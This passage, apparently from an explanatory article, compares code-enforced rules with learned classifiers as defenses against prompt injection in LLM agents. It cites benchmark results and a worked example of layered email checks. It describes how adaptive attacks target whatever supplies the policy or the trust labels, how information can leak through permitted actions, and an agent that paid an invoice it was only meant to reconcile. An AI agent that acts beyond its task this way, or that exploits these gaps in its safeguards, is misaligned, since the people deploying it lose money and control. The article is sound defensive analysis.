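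Checks helped here, whereas system-level defenses ruined usefulness in *AgentDyn*. The likeliest reason is the difference in who wrote the rules and when. Hong and colleagues implemented one set of rules for every task in a narrow job with few tools. In *AgentDyn*, a model worked out new restrictions for each task, across 33 tools on average, partly before it knew what the task would involve. Fixed rules are much harder to write for a general assistant, which is closer to *AgentDyn*, than for an agent that does one well-understood job, like the airline's. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules that applied across tasks.

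### Doubts about the evidence for structural defenses

Researchers have validated these systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from June 2026, warns that the same method made many learned defenses look strong until attackers tailored attacks to them. In the paper's small test on an agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, at 2.6%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one weak model and one hand-written type of attack.

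The warning applies more to some parts of these systems than to others. An attacker's wording can't change the result when code compares two addresses, so adaptive attacks are more likely to succeed against whatever supplies the code with its policy or its facts. In Progent, a model writes the policy. In an information-flow system, a person or program has to label the data, and most systems assume that whatever the user types is trustworthy. If an employee pastes in a supplier's text, that text is wrongly labeled as trusted, and every later check relies on the label. Many systems also prevent forbidden actions better than they prevent leaks, since an agent can reveal information indirectly, for instance through its choice of permitted actions.

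Some requirements don't fit fixed rules at all. Hong and colleagues found four kinds among the 33 that code couldn't enforce:

- the tone an agent should take
- not making up information
- following a procedure in order
- rules that call for common sense

A rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it is hard to enforce in code. Code could keep the compensation tool locked until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would fail a customer who asks for money back. Procedures are a less clear case, because a developer can sometimes enforce the order of the steps by splitting the job among several agents.

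Permitted actions can also do harm. A check on vendors and amounts would not have stopped the agent that paid an invoice it was only supposed to reconcile, and the address check does not stop the customer file from going to the wrong colleague.

### Which layer should decide what

Learned defenses are useful because much of what an operator cares about depends on meaning. A list of addresses can't determine whether an attachment contains personal data, whether a customer has asked for a refund, or whether a payment fits what the user wanted, because these questions depend on language and context. A learned defense can also reject an action that nobody thought to prohibit.

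Code can prevent many of the worst outcomes because preventing them doesn't require any understanding. If code blocks an agent from emailing unknown addresses, exceeding a payment limit or deleting a database, no wording can make the agent do so, whereas a model asked to enforce the same limits will sometimes fail. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing requirements in code where feasible and keeping learned checks for the rest. Yang's measurements also support this combination, since a judge's failures overlapped much less with those of fixed rules than with those of another judge.

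Suppose 80% of the harmful emails an office agent might send would go to unapproved addresses, and the address check stops all of these. If a classifier catches 90% of the rest, 2% of harmful emails get out, compared with 10% for the classifier alone. The difference is larger if somebody finds a wording that always gets past the classifier, because at most 20% of harmful emails then get out with the address check, compared with all of them without it.

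This works only if the learned layer can add restrictions but can't lift those in the code. If an operator let the classifier approve exceptions so that the real auditor gets the file without delay, the worst case would return to 100%, because a request that the classifier wrongly approves would also bypass the address check. It is safer to have a person add the auditor's domain to the list, using contact details from the firm's own records and not from the message that requests the file.
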